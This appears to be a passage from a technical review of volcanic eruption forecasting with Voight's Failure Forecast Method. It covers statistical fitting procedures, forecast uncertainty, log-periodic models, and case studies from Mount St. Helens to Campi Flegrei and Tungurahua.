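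Least squares gave failure dates that were too early on average at all three times and varied widely. The generalized linear model had an average error close to zero and much less scatter. Its forecasts were less precise for earthquakes than for strain, partly because the strain records had daily readings while the earthquake counts were grouped into only ten bins. In a separate set of 200 strain sequences, least squares forecast failure too early in every sequence throughout its last third, even when the data ran up to failure.

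These simulations favour the generalized linear model because they contain exactly the kind of scatter it assumes. Both procedures also used the correct exponent. The real records are a harder test, but there are only three.

Two of the records came from samples of Darley Dale sandstone, which deformed slowly under load until they broke. Bell and colleagues fitted the final third of each record, using strain for one sample and acoustic emissions for the other. The generalized linear model gave steadier and more accurate failure times for both samples.

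The third record was the volcano-tectonic earthquakes before the September 1989 flank eruption of Mount Etna in Sicily. Both procedures consistently forecast dates that were too early, but the generalized linear model came much closer. Least squares often gave a date that had already passed when the forecast was made.

For all three records, the exponent came from earlier analysis of the completed sequence. At Etna, p was 0.6, equivalent to an α of about 2.7. A forecaster in 1989 would not have known this value, so either procedure would have given a larger error. The tests are good evidence against least squares, but they do not show how well its replacement works in real time.

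Bell and colleagues use "Failure Forecast Method" to mean only the least-squares version, which they recommend abandoning while keeping Voight's relation. They attribute the method's poor performance to its wrong assumption about scatter.

The Poisson distribution only approximates the scatter in earthquake counts. One earthquake can trigger others, and these clusters make counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, so an error range that ignores clustering will be too narrow. The scatter may also have a different shape. Ignatieva and colleagues note that Boué and colleagues (2015) found a Gaussian distribution better for the event rates they studied. Analysts should therefore check the scatter at the volcano in question. If far more than one count in twenty falls outside the model's 95% range, the stated error of the forecast date is also wrong.

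### Telling a power law from exponential growth

All the fits so far assume that the rate follows a power law. If it is growing exponentially, there is no failure time to find. Bell, Greenhough and colleagues tested whether the data can distinguish the two, using maximum likelihood and the Bayesian Information Criterion:

BIC = −2 ln L + P ln(n)

Here L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting curve, P is the number of values the analyst had to estimate, and n is the number of observations. A lower BIC is better. In this comparison, both curves had two values to estimate because the analysts already knew the eruption time, so half the difference in BIC is the logarithm of how many times more likely the data are under the better curve.

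In simulations of 500 exponential and 500 power-law sequences of 100 earthquakes each, the BIC identified the correct trend 90% of the time. The success rate fell to 70% with 20 earthquakes and rose to 99% with 1,000. Guessing would be right half the time, so 20 earthquakes provide little help in distinguishing the two trends.

The results for real volcanoes were mixed:

| Record | Better trend | How many times more likely |
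|---|---|---|
| Kilauea, before the 1983 eruption | neither fits | – |
| Mauna Loa, before the 1984 eruption | exponential | – |
| Kilauea, before the August 1981 intrusion | exponential | about 250 |
| Kilauea, before the June 1982 intrusion | exponential | about 1,100 |
| Etna, before the September 1989 eruption | power law | about 36,000 |

No single smooth curve fitted the 1983 Kilauea record, as might be expected of a record that lasted more than five years and included many smaller eruptions and intrusions. At Mauna Loa, most counts fell inside the 95% ranges of both the power law and the exponential, but they stayed below the power law for long stretches and above it for others, so the exponential was preferable. A sandstone sample, by contrast, clearly followed a power law with p = 0.9.

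A volcano whose record looks exponential may still follow a power law, because the two curves differ mainly near the end, where the power law rises steeply. Bell, Greenhough and colleagues took a simulated power-law sequence with p = 0.7 and cut it off 20 days before the rate would have become infinite, as if the eruption had begun then. The remaining data slightly favoured the exponential, making it 1.6 times more likely than the power law. An eruption could cut a real sequence short in this way if, for instance, it starts once the ground has stretched by a certain amount.

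The shortened record also gave the wrong exponent. Fitting it with the eruption as the failure time gave p = 0.22 (α = 5.5), compared with p = 0.71 (α = 2.4) for the complete sequence. This is a problem for forecasters who take α from a volcano's past eruptions, because those values may reflect how early the eruptions began as well as how the rock was breaking.

A forecaster's record is always incomplete, because the precursory sequence has not finished. Bell, Greenhough and colleagues therefore advise against choosing an exponential trend from the record without other information about the volcano. They expect the choice of trend and the forecast eruption date to become reliable only shortly before the eruption. Kilburn's switch from exponential growth to a power law raises the same difficulty.

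### How accurate a forecast can be in the best case

Even if the forecaster knows that the rate follows a power law, random scatter limits how precise the date can be. Bell, Naylor and Main (2013), in *The limits of predictability of volcanic eruptions from accelerating rates of earthquakes*, measured this limit with simulated 500-day earthquake sequences that ended in an eruption. Because the catalogues missed no earthquakes and the rate followed the power law throughout, any error came from estimating the curve from a limited number of random events.

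Among maximum-likelihood forecasts made 25 days before the eruption, 10% missed by more than 8 days if the exponent was known in advance, and by more than 18 days if it was not. The eruption was always on day 500. The table gives each procedure's average forecast date, with the range containing the middle 90% of forecasts in brackets.

| Procedure | Forecast on day 425 | Forecast on day 475 | Forecast on day 495 |
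|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 500 (417–607) | 497 (439–563) | 494 (445–551) |
| Generalized linear model | 503 (468–555) | 496 (485–509) | 491 (487–495) |
| Maximum likelihood, exponent known | 505 (471–555) | 501 (492–512) | 500 (499–502) |
| Maximum likelihood, exponent unknown | 536 (435–684) | 507 (482–554) | 501 (497–505) |

The errors are lopsided, and the figures of 8 and 18 days cover only forecasts that were too early. On day 475, one forecast in twenty was more than 12 days late with a known exponent and more than 54 days late with an unknown one. Stating the error as "plus or minus 18 days" would understate the more dangerous error, in which the eruption comes weeks before the forecast date. Forecasters should give the earliest and latest plausible dates separately.

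Least squares was almost right on average here, and much less biased than in the 2011 simulations. Its main fault was that its estimates varied widely. Five days before the eruption, their 90% range still covered more than 100 days, compared with three days for maximum likelihood with a known exponent.

The generalized linear model did well at first, but on day 495 its forecasts were nine days too early on average, so most of the forecast dates had already passed. Wide bins probably explain this. If the analysts used ten bins, as in 2011, each would have covered about 50 days by then, averaging out the steep rise at the end. Shorter bins should help, but maximum likelihood avoids the problem, so it is the better choice when individual earthquake times are available.

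Knowing the exponent helped most when the forecast was made long before the eruption. On day 425, it narrowed the maximum-likelihood range from 249 days to 84. If past eruptions of the same volcano give a reliable exponent, the forecaster should use it. Otherwise, fixing p at 1 narrows the range without making the forecast more accurate. Bell and colleagues suggested in 2011 that analysts repeat the fit with many trial values of p and combine the results, so that the stated error includes the uncertainty in the exponent.

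The error shrinks roughly in proportion to the time left. With a known exponent, the early side of the range was 29 days when 75 remained, 8 when 25 remained and 1 when 5 remained. This is because an accelerating sequence provides data slowly until the end. In one example sequence from the study, with k = 50 and p = 0.9, the rate starts at about one earthquake every five days and reaches only about three a day when 25 days remain. The sequence produces about 50 earthquakes while the time left falls from 50 days to 25, and about 40 while it falls from ten days to five. Each halving of the time left therefore adds a similar amount of data, and a forecaster who wants a date accurate to within a day has to wait until only a few days remain.

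The method did worse on real sequences than on simulated ones, especially close to the eruption. Bell, Naylor and Main found that the real rates departed systematically from the ideal curve, which suggests that several processes were acting at once. The error ranges from the simulations are therefore the smallest a forecaster should expect from records of this kind, and a real forecast needs a wider range.

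### Why false alarms are built in

Bell, Naylor and Main conclude that false alarms follow from the mathematics of the power law, even for a volcano that behaves ideally and does erupt. In their simulations, the eruption came on day 500. With the exponent unknown, one in twenty forecasts made on day 475 put the eruption before day 482, so a forecaster relying on one of these would have warned of an eruption within a week when it was 25 days away. On day 425, one in twenty put the eruption within ten days, when it was 75 days away.

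These early dates arise because a power law has the same shape on every timescale, whether the time left falls from 100 days to 50 or from ten hours to five. A steep rise over the past week could be the final stage of a long sequence, or a random cluster of earthquakes on top of a much slower trend. The fitted curve can match the cluster if the failure time is set soon after it, and the forecast moves later only when the following days are quieter than predicted.

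Forecasters also repeat the calculation as new data arrive, and each repeat could produce an alarming date by chance. Successive forecasts share most of their data, so they are not independent. Still, the probability that at least one forecast in a long sequence is badly early must be higher than the probability for any single forecast.

The method can also give a date when activity is not accelerating. If the true rate is constant, the five counts in a short record are equally likely to come in any order. A rising pattern is as likely as its reverse, so a line fitted to the inverse rates slopes downwards, and gives a failure date, about half the time. Before issuing a forecast, the analyst should check that an accelerating curve describes the record clearly better than a constant rate, as Chastin and Main did for Kilauea.

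Maximum likelihood also fails if the record ends at the exact moment of the latest earthquake and p is below 1. As the fitted failure time approaches that moment, the predicted earthquake rate there grows without limit, while the predicted total number of earthquakes stays finite. The log-likelihood therefore grows without limit too, and the "best" forecast after any earthquake is an immediate eruption. The analyst can keep the log-likelihood finite by ending the record at a time fixed in advance, such as midnight, although an earthquake a few minutes before midnight can still make the forecast date earlier.

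## Forecasting from records that speed up in bursts

At many volcanoes, unrest speeds up, slackens for days or years, then speeds up again, so the forecast date depends heavily on which part of the record the analyst fits. Even when the underlying trend is smooth, a random cluster of earthquakes can distort the fit.

Suppose a network records 10, 12.5, 16.7, 16.7, 16.7 and 25 earthquakes a day on days 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. On day 4, a straight line through the inverse rates gives a failure time of day 10. On day 8, a line through the latest three points is flat and gives no date. On day 10, all six points give day 18, the latest four give day 25 and the latest two give day 14, and none of these choices of points is obviously wrong.

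Andrea Bevilacqua and colleagues treat the bursts as random noise around a smooth trend and calculate how far that noise could shift the forecast date. Qinghua Lei and Didier Sornette instead consider the bursts part of the approach to failure and use their timing to help estimate when failure will occur.

### Adding noise to Voight's relation

Bevilacqua and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Enhancement of the Failure Forecast Method Using a Stochastic Differential Equation*, start from the quantity η = rate^(1−α), which falls along a straight line and reaches zero at the failure time. They let η wander off the line and drift back. Over a short time dt it changes by

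dη = −(α − 1)A dt + γ(line − η) dt + σ dW

The first term is the usual steady fall. The second pulls η back towards the line, more strongly the further away it is. The third adds a random change, where dW is drawn from a normal distribution with variance dt and σ sets the strength. Financial analysts use the same equation, the Hull–White model, for interest rates, which tend to return to a long-term path after market shocks.

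The constant γ determines how long a disturbance lasts. In most of the examples 1/γ is 15 days, so a disturbance loses 63% of its size in 15 days and 95% in 45. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Estimate α with the log-rate versus log-acceleration technique or the hindsight technique.
2. Fit a straight line to rate^(1−α), which gives A and the starting value of the line.
3. Choose σ so that the simulated scatter around the line, whose variance settles at σ²/(2γ), matches the scatter in the data.
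4. Simulate thousands of possible continuations and note when each one first reaches zero.

The times from the last step form a probability distribution for t_f. In the earlier worked example, the line falls by 0.01 a day and reaches zero on day 10. If the data scattered around it with a standard deviation of 0.01, simulations started on day 8 would give failure times with a standard deviation of about half a day. For simulations started much earlier, the standard deviation would level off at about one day, because the pull towards the line stops the disturbances from accumulating. That spread is far too narrow, because it doesn't include the uncertainty in the line's position.

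The researchers therefore compared three versions. The first leaves out the noise and varies only α and the fitted line within their margins of error. The second keeps the best-fitting line and adds only the noise. The third, called "doubly stochastic", draws a line from the plausible range and then adds noise to it. Each plausible line gives its own probability of failure on a given day, so with the third version the researchers can report the average of these probabilities and their 95th percentile, which is meant as a worst case.

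### Four old records

Bevilacqua and colleagues tested the three versions on four records from Voight's 1988 article: ground movement at Mount St. Helens in 1981 and in 1982, earthquake strain at Bezymianny in 1960, and movement of the slope above the Vajont Dam in 1963. All three gave average dates within about three days of the event when they used the complete records and α from the hindsight technique.

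The value of α affected the forecasts more than the choice of version did. For Mount St. Helens in 1981, the hindsight technique gave an α of about 1.6 and a date one day early. The log-rate versus log-acceleration technique, the only one of the two that a forecaster can use before an eruption, gave an α of 1.3 and dates 11 to 14 days late, outside the error range in every version.

The researchers then repeated two of the forecasts with an earlier data cutoff. The table gives, in days, the error of the average forecast date, with the range around that average in brackets.

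| Record | Time before eruption | Uncertain line only | Noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount St. Helens, 1982 | 20 days | 90 late (−89 to +384) | 40 late (−18 to +17) | 80 late (−82 to +301) |
| Mount St. Helens, 1982 | 15 days | 37 late (−39 to +125) | 18 late (−12 to +12) | 30 late (−35 to +86) |
| Mount St. Helens, 1982 | 10 days | on time (−6 to +11) | 1 early (−3 to +3) | close to the line-only result |
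| Bezymianny, 1960 | 17 days | 21 late (−32 to +135) | 4 late (−9 to +10) | 12 late (−20 to +86) |
| Bezymianny, 1960 | 10 days | 3 late (−10 to +18) | on time (−6 to +7) | 2 late (−10 to +17) |
| Bezymianny, 1960 | 5 days | 1 early (−3 to +6) | 2 early (−2 to +3) | close to the line-only result |

The noise-only version gave ranges that were too narrow at Mount St. Helens, where they missed the eruption at both 20 and 15 days ahead. Combining both sources of error narrowed the widest ranges somewhat, because noise can push a curve to zero that would otherwise flatten out above the axis. Even so, a forecast 20 days ahead with a range more than a year wide is of little use for planning an evacuation. Forecasters can at least see from the results when the calculation is failing. Twenty days before the Mount St. Helens eruption, more than 15% of the simulated curves never reached zero, and five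 days before the Bezymianny eruption, the calculation gave about a 15% chance that the failure time had already passed.

These replays are also easier than real forecasts because α still came from the complete record, as in the Etna test by Bell and colleagues.

The paper concludes that the doubly stochastic version has more forecasting skill. This conclusion rests mainly on the 95th percentile, which put the probability of failure on the actual eruption day at 6 to 16% in the replays. The average probabilities were very similar to those from the version without noise. A 95th percentile is normally higher than the average on every day, including days when nothing happens, so a higher value on the right day is weak evidence of skill. The stronger argument for the method is that it gives decision-makers a range that reflects the uncertainty instead of a single date.

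### Campi Flegrei from 2011 to 2020

Campi Flegrei is a caldera, or broad volcanic depression, almost 15 km wide and just west of Naples. It last erupted in 1538, and about 350,000 people live there. The ground rose by 0.75 m in 1950–53, 1.70 m in 1969–72 and 1.85 m in 1982–84, each time without an eruption. It then sank by about 0.8 m until 2005 and has been rising since.

The first application of the stochastic method there came from Bevilacqua, Patra and colleagues (2020), in *First application of the failure forecast method*. They used horizontal ground movement from January 2011 to March 2020 at eleven satellite positioning (GPS) stations, leaving out three others that showed no clear acceleration. The chance of reaching the failure time depended strongly on the station:

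| Movement at the station | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 cm | 31–36% | 59–64% | 92–94% |
| About 20 cm | 6–12% | 28–40% | 74–82% |
| About 10 cm | 0–0.4% | 0.2–9% | 22–63% |

If the caldera is approaching a single failure, every station should give the same date for it, even one that moves half as fast throughout, just as a network that detects half of the earthquakes gives the same date. Much of the disagreement therefore probably comes from noise, which distorts the weaker records more. The highest figures may be the most reliable, but quoting them alone would hide how much the result depends on the instrument's location.

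Bevilacqua and colleagues call it "speculative" to interpret the failure time as the start of an eruption.

### Twenty years of speed-ups and slow-downs

Two years later, in a longer study, *Data analysis of the unsteadily accelerating GPS and seismic records*, Bevilacqua, De Martino and colleagues (2022) used data from 2000 to 2020. They found that ground movement and earthquakes had both accelerated over the long term since 2005. Within that trend, the two had sped up and slowed down together, with seven main peaks about 3.2 years apart and smaller peaks in between. There were also signs of a longer cycle of 6.5 to 9 years. The cause of the cycles is unclear. Pulses of deep fluid could explain them, and the researchers could not rule out an influence from rainfall.

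They smoothed the record by averaging each rate over the previous two years. To stop short swarms from dominating, they also counted at most one earthquake a day, which cut the total from 4,845 to about 900. They then fitted the last ten, five or three years. The table shows the time to failure in years from 1 January 2021, with the 90% range in brackets.

| Record | 10-year fit | 5-year fit | 3-year fit |
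|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal ground movement | 6 (0 to 21) | 21 (10 to more than 25) | 9 (4 to 21) |
| Earthquake count | 3 (0 to 11) | 5 (1 to 12) | 3 (1 to 8) |
| Earthquake strain | 1 (0 to 7) | 4 (0 to 10) | 1 (0 to 5) |

For ground movement, shortening the fit from ten years to five moved the central date from 2027 to 2042, and shortening it to three years moved the date back to 2030. The earthquake records gave steadier but much earlier dates. Strain gave the earliest dates because a few large earthquakes dominate it, and earthquakes above magnitude 3 had occurred only in 2019 and 2020.

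The study also calculated what the method would have forecast at different times over the previous two decades. If a volcano followed Voight's relation exactly, the forecast time to eruption would shrink by one year every year. With three-year fits, it instead became short in 2006–07, 2011–13, 2016–17 and 2019–20 and grew longer in between. A forecaster relying on these fits would have raised the alarm several times over temporary speed-ups. Ten-year fits gave a steadier decline after 2012, but they respond slowly to real changes in the volcano.

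The ground-movement forecasts have a further weakness. The researchers drew α from between 1.2 and 2.0, so every accelerating curve they simulated had a failure time. Yet they also found that the acceleration of the ground had no significant trend, with the vertical rate rising by about 0.6 cm a year each year. Under Voight's relation with α above 1, the acceleration should have grown as the rate grew. A constant acceleration means α = 0, for which there is no failure time. The case for a finite date was better for earthquakes, whose count grew faster than an exponential. (Kilburn's theory allows the two records to diverge in this way as the crust starts to break rather than stretch.)

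Bevilacqua and colleagues warn that the results are not probabilities of an eruption. The "critical state" at the failure time could be a change in the volcano's structure, after which a new process with its own trend might begin. They add that the acceleration could slow down.

### The unrest in 2026

The acceleration has continued. In April, Zaccagnino, Sornette and colleagues (2026) reported in *Accelerating unrest at Campi Flegrei signals a critical transition* that the ground had risen 1.6 to 1.7 m since 2005, about twice the 78 cm reached by the end of 2020. A growing share of the vent gases came from deep magma. The researchers found no evidence of an imminent eruption, and the gas data could be explained without magma having moved to shallow depth.

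These observations allow a first check of the older forecasts. The central dates from the earthquake records, between 2022 and 2026, passed while the unrest was still building. So did the whole 90% range of the three-year strain fit, which ended around the start of 2026. The wider ranges from the other fits have not yet ended. The five-year deadline in the 2020 study also passed, but its highest probability was only 36%, so this is little evidence against it.

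Zaccagnino and colleagues compared exponential growth with a curve that has a finite failure time. The finite-time curve fitted both ground movement and earthquake strain better for most of the starting dates they tried. Their combined estimate of the failure time is 2033, with a 95% range from early 2030 to mid-2034. Ground movement alone gives late 2033, and earthquake strain alone gives mid-2031. They project a total uplift of about 4 m by the early 2030s if the trend continues. The failure time could mark an eruption, the peak of the uplift, or some other change.

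The range of about four years is much narrower than the 2022 ranges, and probably too narrow. It depends on one curve continuing to describe a volcano whose earlier forecast dates moved repeatedly. The strain fit also uses regression on a running total, a method that Bell, Greenhough and colleagues rejected as statistically invalid.

### Bursts that come closer together

The stochastic method would treat a pause followed by a burst as a disturbance. But in the model Lei and Sornette apply to volcanoes, the bursts come closer together as failure approaches, so their spacing contains information about the date of failure.

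The idea came from earthquake research. Sornette and Sammis (1995), in *Complex Critical Exponents from Renormalization Group theory of Earthquakes*, argued that rupture is intermittent and that this adds regular oscillations to the usual power law. An ordinary power law looks the same however much one stretches the time left before failure, but if rupture proceeds in steps, the pattern repeats only when one stretches it by a particular factor, such as two.

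Mathematically, this amounts to giving the power law a complex exponent, m + iω, where i is the square root of −1. The extra part turns into a wave:

(t_f − t)^(m+iω) = (t_f − t)^m × {cos[ω ln(t_f − t)] + i sin[ω ln(t_f − t)]}

Keeping the real part, and allowing for a different starting point and strength, gives the formula in Lei, Sornette and colleagues (2025), in *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment*:

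Ω(t) = A + {B + C cos[ω ln(t_f − t) − φ]} × (t_f − t)^m

Here Ω is the running total of the precursor, such as uplift or the number of earthquakes, rather than its rate. The analyst has to estimate seven values:

- t_f is the failure time.
- A is the total reached at failure. (It is not the A in Voight's relation.)
- B sets the size of the smooth trend, and is negative for a total that rises.
- m sets how sharply the trend steepens. Between 0 and 1, the total stays finite at t_f while its rate becomes infinite.
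- C sets the size of the oscillations.
- ω sets how quickly the oscillations shorten. Each cycle is e^(2π/ω) times as long as the next.
- φ shifts the oscillations earlier or later without changing the ratio between them.

The formula is called "log-periodic" because its waves are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the time left. With ω = 9.06, each cycle is twice as long as the next. Bursts on days 0, 40 and 60 would then be followed by bursts on days 70, 75 and 77.5, with the gaps shrinking to zero on day 80. The forecaster gets a date from the spacing alone, even if the size of the bursts is hard to interpret.

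A date calculated this way can be sensitive to the timing of a single burst. If the third burst in the same example came on day 64 instead of day 60, the gaps would be 40 and 24 days and the forecast failure time would move to day 100. Fitting the whole curve makes better use of the data than timing three bursts, but a long pause late in the record will still have a large effect on the forecast date.

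Without the oscillations, the formula gives a power law for the rate, with p = 1 − m. An m between 0 and 1 therefore corresponds to an α above 2, whereas most published values of α for volcanoes are close to 2 or below. These results do not necessarily conflict, because adding oscillations can change the fitted exponent. For the same reason, values from the two kinds of fit are not interchangeable.

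Campi Flegrei shows that bursts alone are not enough for this model. Its main peaks between 2000 and 2019 came 2.8, 3.4, 2.8, 3.5, 3.4 and 3.3 years apart, with no sign of shortening. Zaccagnino and colleagues looked for log-periodic oscillations there and found none. They suggest that the damage is scattered through the crust and has not yet joined into a connected failure structure. The lack of oscillations could equally mean that this volcano will never follow the pattern.

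### The test on 34 eruptions

Lei and Sornette tested the model on unrest before 34 historical eruptions worldwide. They used parametric tests, which assume a particular form for the oscillations or the noise, and nonparametric tests, which assume less. They concluded that log-periodic oscillations around the power law were statistically significant. They proposed several possible causes, including magma-filled cracks that advance side by side, and a cycle in which earthquakes relieve stress while the rock slowly weakens.

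This is much broader evidence than the one or two eruptions behind many variants of the Failure Forecast Method. It bears on whether the oscillations exist, but not on whether they improve a forecast. Because all 34 episodes ended in eruptions, the test cannot show how often the same pattern appears in unrest that subsides without an eruption. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that all earlier uses of the model on volcanoes were retrospective and open to hindsight bias. They are now testing it in real time at Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano off Oregon.

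Their procedure for that test limits some of the analyst's freedom. It groups the data by week, requires at least 30 weekly points and uses a fixed statistical rule to choose where the fit starts, so the analyst does not choose the window by eye. It accepts values of ω from 2.5 to 25. If m is above 1, they conclude that no failure time is foreseeable yet, so not every record has to produce a date.

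One way to estimate the error is to shuffle the differences between the data and the fitted curve, add them back to the curve to make many artificial records, and fit each record again. Another is to fit curves through the upper and lower parts of the scatter. If these procedures give widely different dates, that is a sign that the fit is unstable.

### Real oscillations or fitted noise

The limits on ω still allow a wide range of spacings. At ω = 2.5, each cycle is about twelve times as long as the next, and at ω = 25 it is only 1.3 times as long. Almost any uneven record will contain some bumps that match a spacing in this range.

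The model also needs three more parameters than the same curve without oscillations. Under the Bayesian Information Criterion, with 30 data points, the oscillations would have to make the data about 160 times more likely to justify the extra parameters. This test is less strict than it appears because it assumes independent errors, which running totals do not have.

Running totals can even create false oscillations. *Re-examination of log-periodicity observed in the seismic precursors*, a paper on the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, describes how. Adding up random noise smooths out its fast changes and leaves slow swings. In a record of limited length, these swings have a most likely frequency. If the measurements are also spaced roughly evenly in the logarithm of time, as they tend to be when earthquakes come faster and faster, the swings look log-periodic although the noise has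 no such pattern.

The same paper counts an early earthquake prediction made with this approach as a failure if both the time and the magnitude had to be right, but notes that one prediction proves little. *Artifactual log-periodicity in finite size data* found a stronger log-periodic signal in real aftershock sequences than in synthetic ones, but called the overall case "quite weak".

Supporters can reply that a pattern too weak to establish in one record may become convincing across many. *Statistical Significance of Periodicity and Log-Periodicity with Heavy-Tailed Correlated Noise* makes this argument for a study of vortices, where the strongest oscillation in each data set had about the same log-frequency. It could also strengthen the case for volcanoes, since 34 eruptions are more persuasive together than separately. But if summed noise tends to produce a particular frequency, records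 of similar length prepared in the same way could agree for that reason alone.

A fair test therefore applies the same fitting procedure to artificial records that match the real ones in length, roughness and accumulated noise but have no log-periodic pattern. Economists have done this for stock prices, where analysts use the same formula to look for bubbles. In S&P 500 data, the usual significance thresholds produced too many false detections, and many of the apparent patterns failed the stricter test. This result comes from stock markets, not volcanoes, so it does not refute the findings from the 34 eruptions. But it means that a significant oscillation is convincing only if the test has allowed for how easily the fitting procedure finds one in noise.

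## Eruptions the method dated well in hindsight

In most published successes of the Failure Forecast Method, an analyst fitted a smooth curve, often just a straight line through the inverse rate, after the eruption. The clearest exception is Volcán de Colima in Mexico, where two scientists used a version of the method in November 1998 to forecast an eruption a week before it began. Geologists at Mount St. Helens also predicted eruptions in advance, but they began doing so years before Voight published the method's equation.

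### Mount St. Helens before and after the equation

After the catastrophic eruption of 18 May 1980, Mount St. Helens built a lava dome in its crater through a series of much smaller eruptions. Geologists learned from these what usually preceded an eruption. At first they could warn only tens of minutes to a few hours ahead. Beginning with the eruption of mid-April 1981, they gave the warnings of three days to three weeks that Swanson and colleagues describe.

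In March 1982 notices collected in *Mount St. Helens Volcano Updates*, the USGS narrowed its prediction of an eruption. It first expected one within three weeks. On the evening of 15 March, as the ground movement sped up, it shortened this to between one and five days. The volcano erupted on 19 March. The USGS based these advisories on rates of ground movement and comparison with earlier eruptions, not on a computed failure time. In the first advisory, it also warned that the earthquakes looked different from those before the eruptions of 1980 and 1981.

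Other instruments helped with the timing. *Seismic precursors to the Mount St. Helens eruptions in 1981 and 1982* (1983) reports that scientists used the energy released by shallow low-frequency earthquakes in predicting every eruption after October 1980. A sudden upward turn in the curve of total seismic energy gave a few hours' notice. Tiltmeters helped scientists accurately predict all six lava eruptions between June 1981 and August 1982, according to *Eruption prediction aided by electronic tiltmeter data at Mount St. Helens*.

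From June 1980 to the end of 1984, the geologists missed only two extrusions of lava. Both followed explosions that blew away much of the dome. *Forecasts and predictions of eruptive activity at Mount St. Helens, USA* explains that this reduced the pressure on the magma, which could then emerge without the usual warning signs. USGS considered its record the best at any volcano up to then, but cautioned in *Mount St. Helens Volcano Updates* that no large explosive eruption had tested it.

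In 1988, Voight fitted his examples in hindsight, including two of these episodes and Tokarev's record from Bezymianny. In the replays by Bevilacqua and colleagues, the forecast for the 1982 eruption of Mount St. Helens came close to the actual date only about ten days beforehand.

Voight and Cornelius then showed how the method "might have been used" to predict two episodes of dome growth, in 1985 and 1986. In *Feasibility study for the materials science approach to volcanic eruption prediction*, Cornelius (1992) simulated forecasts of three eruptions from those years, combining the graphical technique with curve fits and eruption windows. Later fits by Hao and colleagues dated the October 1986 eruption to within about two days.

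Cornelius also collected surveyed distances, tilt, fault movement and earthquake data from 20 dome-building events between 1980 and 1986. The average α was between 1.38 and 1.62, so a tangent line drawn ten days before an eruption would have pointed to a date four to six days later. Cornelius calls these early dates conservative. They are safer than late ones, although people who evacuate for an early date may return before the eruption starts.

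The live predictions are the more impressive achievement, but they do not count as successes for Voight's equation. They show that Mount St. Helens was a favourable place to try it. The same dome kept growing in much the same way, and geologists could measure the crater floor directly beside it.

### Redoubt's explosions of 1989–90

Redoubt, in Alaska, produced 23 major explosive events between December 1989 and April 1990. A Boeing 747 flew into ash from one of the first events and lost power in all its engines, but the crew restarted them in time to land in Anchorage.

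The forecasts for Redoubt used only shaking, measured as RSAM. The best example is the eruption of 2 January 1990. Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Redoubt 1989/12* describes a large, over-steepened lava dome that grew over the vent from 22 December until 17:48 on 2 January, when the first of two powerful explosions occurred. Cornelius judged in hindsight that the change in shaking had been consistent, long and strong enough to support a forecast. Cornelius and Voight (1994), in *Seismological aspects of the 1989-1990 eruption at Redoubt Volcano, Alaska*, applied the method to both RSAM and SSAM, which measures shaking in separate frequency bands.

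The observatory issued warnings before the eruptions of 14 December and 2 January, based largely on swarms of long-period earthquakes. Here too, scientists could give a warning without the equation, though it might have added a date.

Cornelius found the explosions of spring 1990 harder to evaluate. Shaking even decreased before some of them, and with only one type of data, the shaking record could not be checked against an independent one.

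### Soufrière Hills in November 1995

*Forecasting Volcanic Eruptions* fits a straight line to the inverse rate of earthquakes at Soufrière Hills from 1 to 14 November 1995. In hindsight, this line dated the eruption to within about a day.

On the fitted curve, the rate climbs from 27 earthquakes a day to nearly 300 in two weeks, matching the tenfold increase that Kilburn and Voight (1998) reported in *Slow rock fracture as eruption precursor at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat*. They attributed the increase to stress corrosion, with hot fluids chemically attacking the rock around the magma. In their model, the magma's path to the surface may grow in episodes rather than smoothly.

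Cornelius had worked out what stress corrosion implies for the exponent:

α = (2n − 2)/n

where n describes how strongly the speed of a crack depends on the stress at its tip. The formula always gives an α below 2. The values from Mount St. Helens would need an n of about 3 to 5, while an n of 20 gives 1.9, which would look almost straight on an inverse-rate plot. Stress corrosion is therefore compatible with the line at Soufrière Hills, as is Kilburn's later theory.

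The earthquakes before November gave no failure time. On the November line, the inverse rate halves by about the 8th, so a forecaster who followed Kilburn's rule of waiting for this halving would have had about a week left. The date they obtained would have depended on the scatter in the first eight daily counts.

The choice of points adds further uncertainty. Kilburn (2003), in *Multiscale fracturing as a key to forecasting volcanic eruptions*, expected the earthquake rate to oscillate around its rising trend and recommended following the peaks. The method was applied to Soufrière Hills and Pinatubo after both had erupted. Peaks are easy to pick out in a finished record, but a forecaster can't tell whether the latest high point is a peak until the rate drops.

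### Regular earthquakes at Tungurahua

The retrospective forecasts for Tungurahua are among the most detailed for any single explosion. The volcano began a long eruption in 1999, with active episodes separated by months of quiet. Its explosion at 11:46 UTC on 14 July 2013 was the largest of that eruption up to then and sent ash 8.3 km above the vent. Most of the material came from a dense plug in the conduit and little was fresh magma, which suggests that gas pressure had built up under a seal.

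The long-period earthquakes before the eruption were so small that only one station, high on the volcano, recorded them well. Bell and colleagues searched its record by hand and found 960 earthquakes in the last 24 hours, while the observatory's own catalogue contained 427. Most had very similar waveforms, so they must have come from the same source. Volcanologists call such events "drumbeat" earthquakes because they occur at nearly regular intervals.

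A forecaster needs fewer earthquakes to estimate their average rate when they are regular than when they are random. Suppose the average gap between earthquakes is 60 seconds. If they are random, the gaps also have a standard deviation of 60 seconds, and an average over 100 gaps has a typical error of 6 seconds. At Tungurahua, the average gap was about 1.5 times the standard deviation. Gaps averaging 60 seconds would therefore have a standard deviation of 40 seconds, and the typical error over 100 gaps would be 4 seconds. Matching that precision would take 225 random gaps. Forecasters extrapolate from the way the gaps shrink, so measuring them more precisely narrows the range of possible eruption dates. Regular earthquakes also form fewer chance clusters that could be mistaken for an acceleration.

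To benefit from this, the analyst needs a model that allows for regularity, such as the gamma model. Using the Tungurahua record up to 200 minutes before the explosion, Ignatieva and colleagues obtained a modestly smaller standard deviation for the failure time with the gamma model (1.7 hours) than with the Poisson model (2.1 hours).

The inverse of the earthquake rate fell in a nearly straight line. When Bell and colleagues replayed the forecasts, the predicted time stayed about an hour too late until roughly three hours before the explosion, when earthquakes began to overlap. The actual time was within the error range.

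The forecast took time to become useful. Ignatieva and colleagues started their record at 06:00 on 13 July, almost 30 hours before the explosion, and added the data in 50 steps. At first the error ranges were very wide. About 15 hours before the explosion, after some 190 earthquakes, the central estimate stabilised, but it was still about six hours too late. It was most accurate about five hours before the explosion. A forecaster would thus have had a reasonable estimate for perhaps half a day, and would have needed to stop trusting new earthquake counts towards the end of that period.

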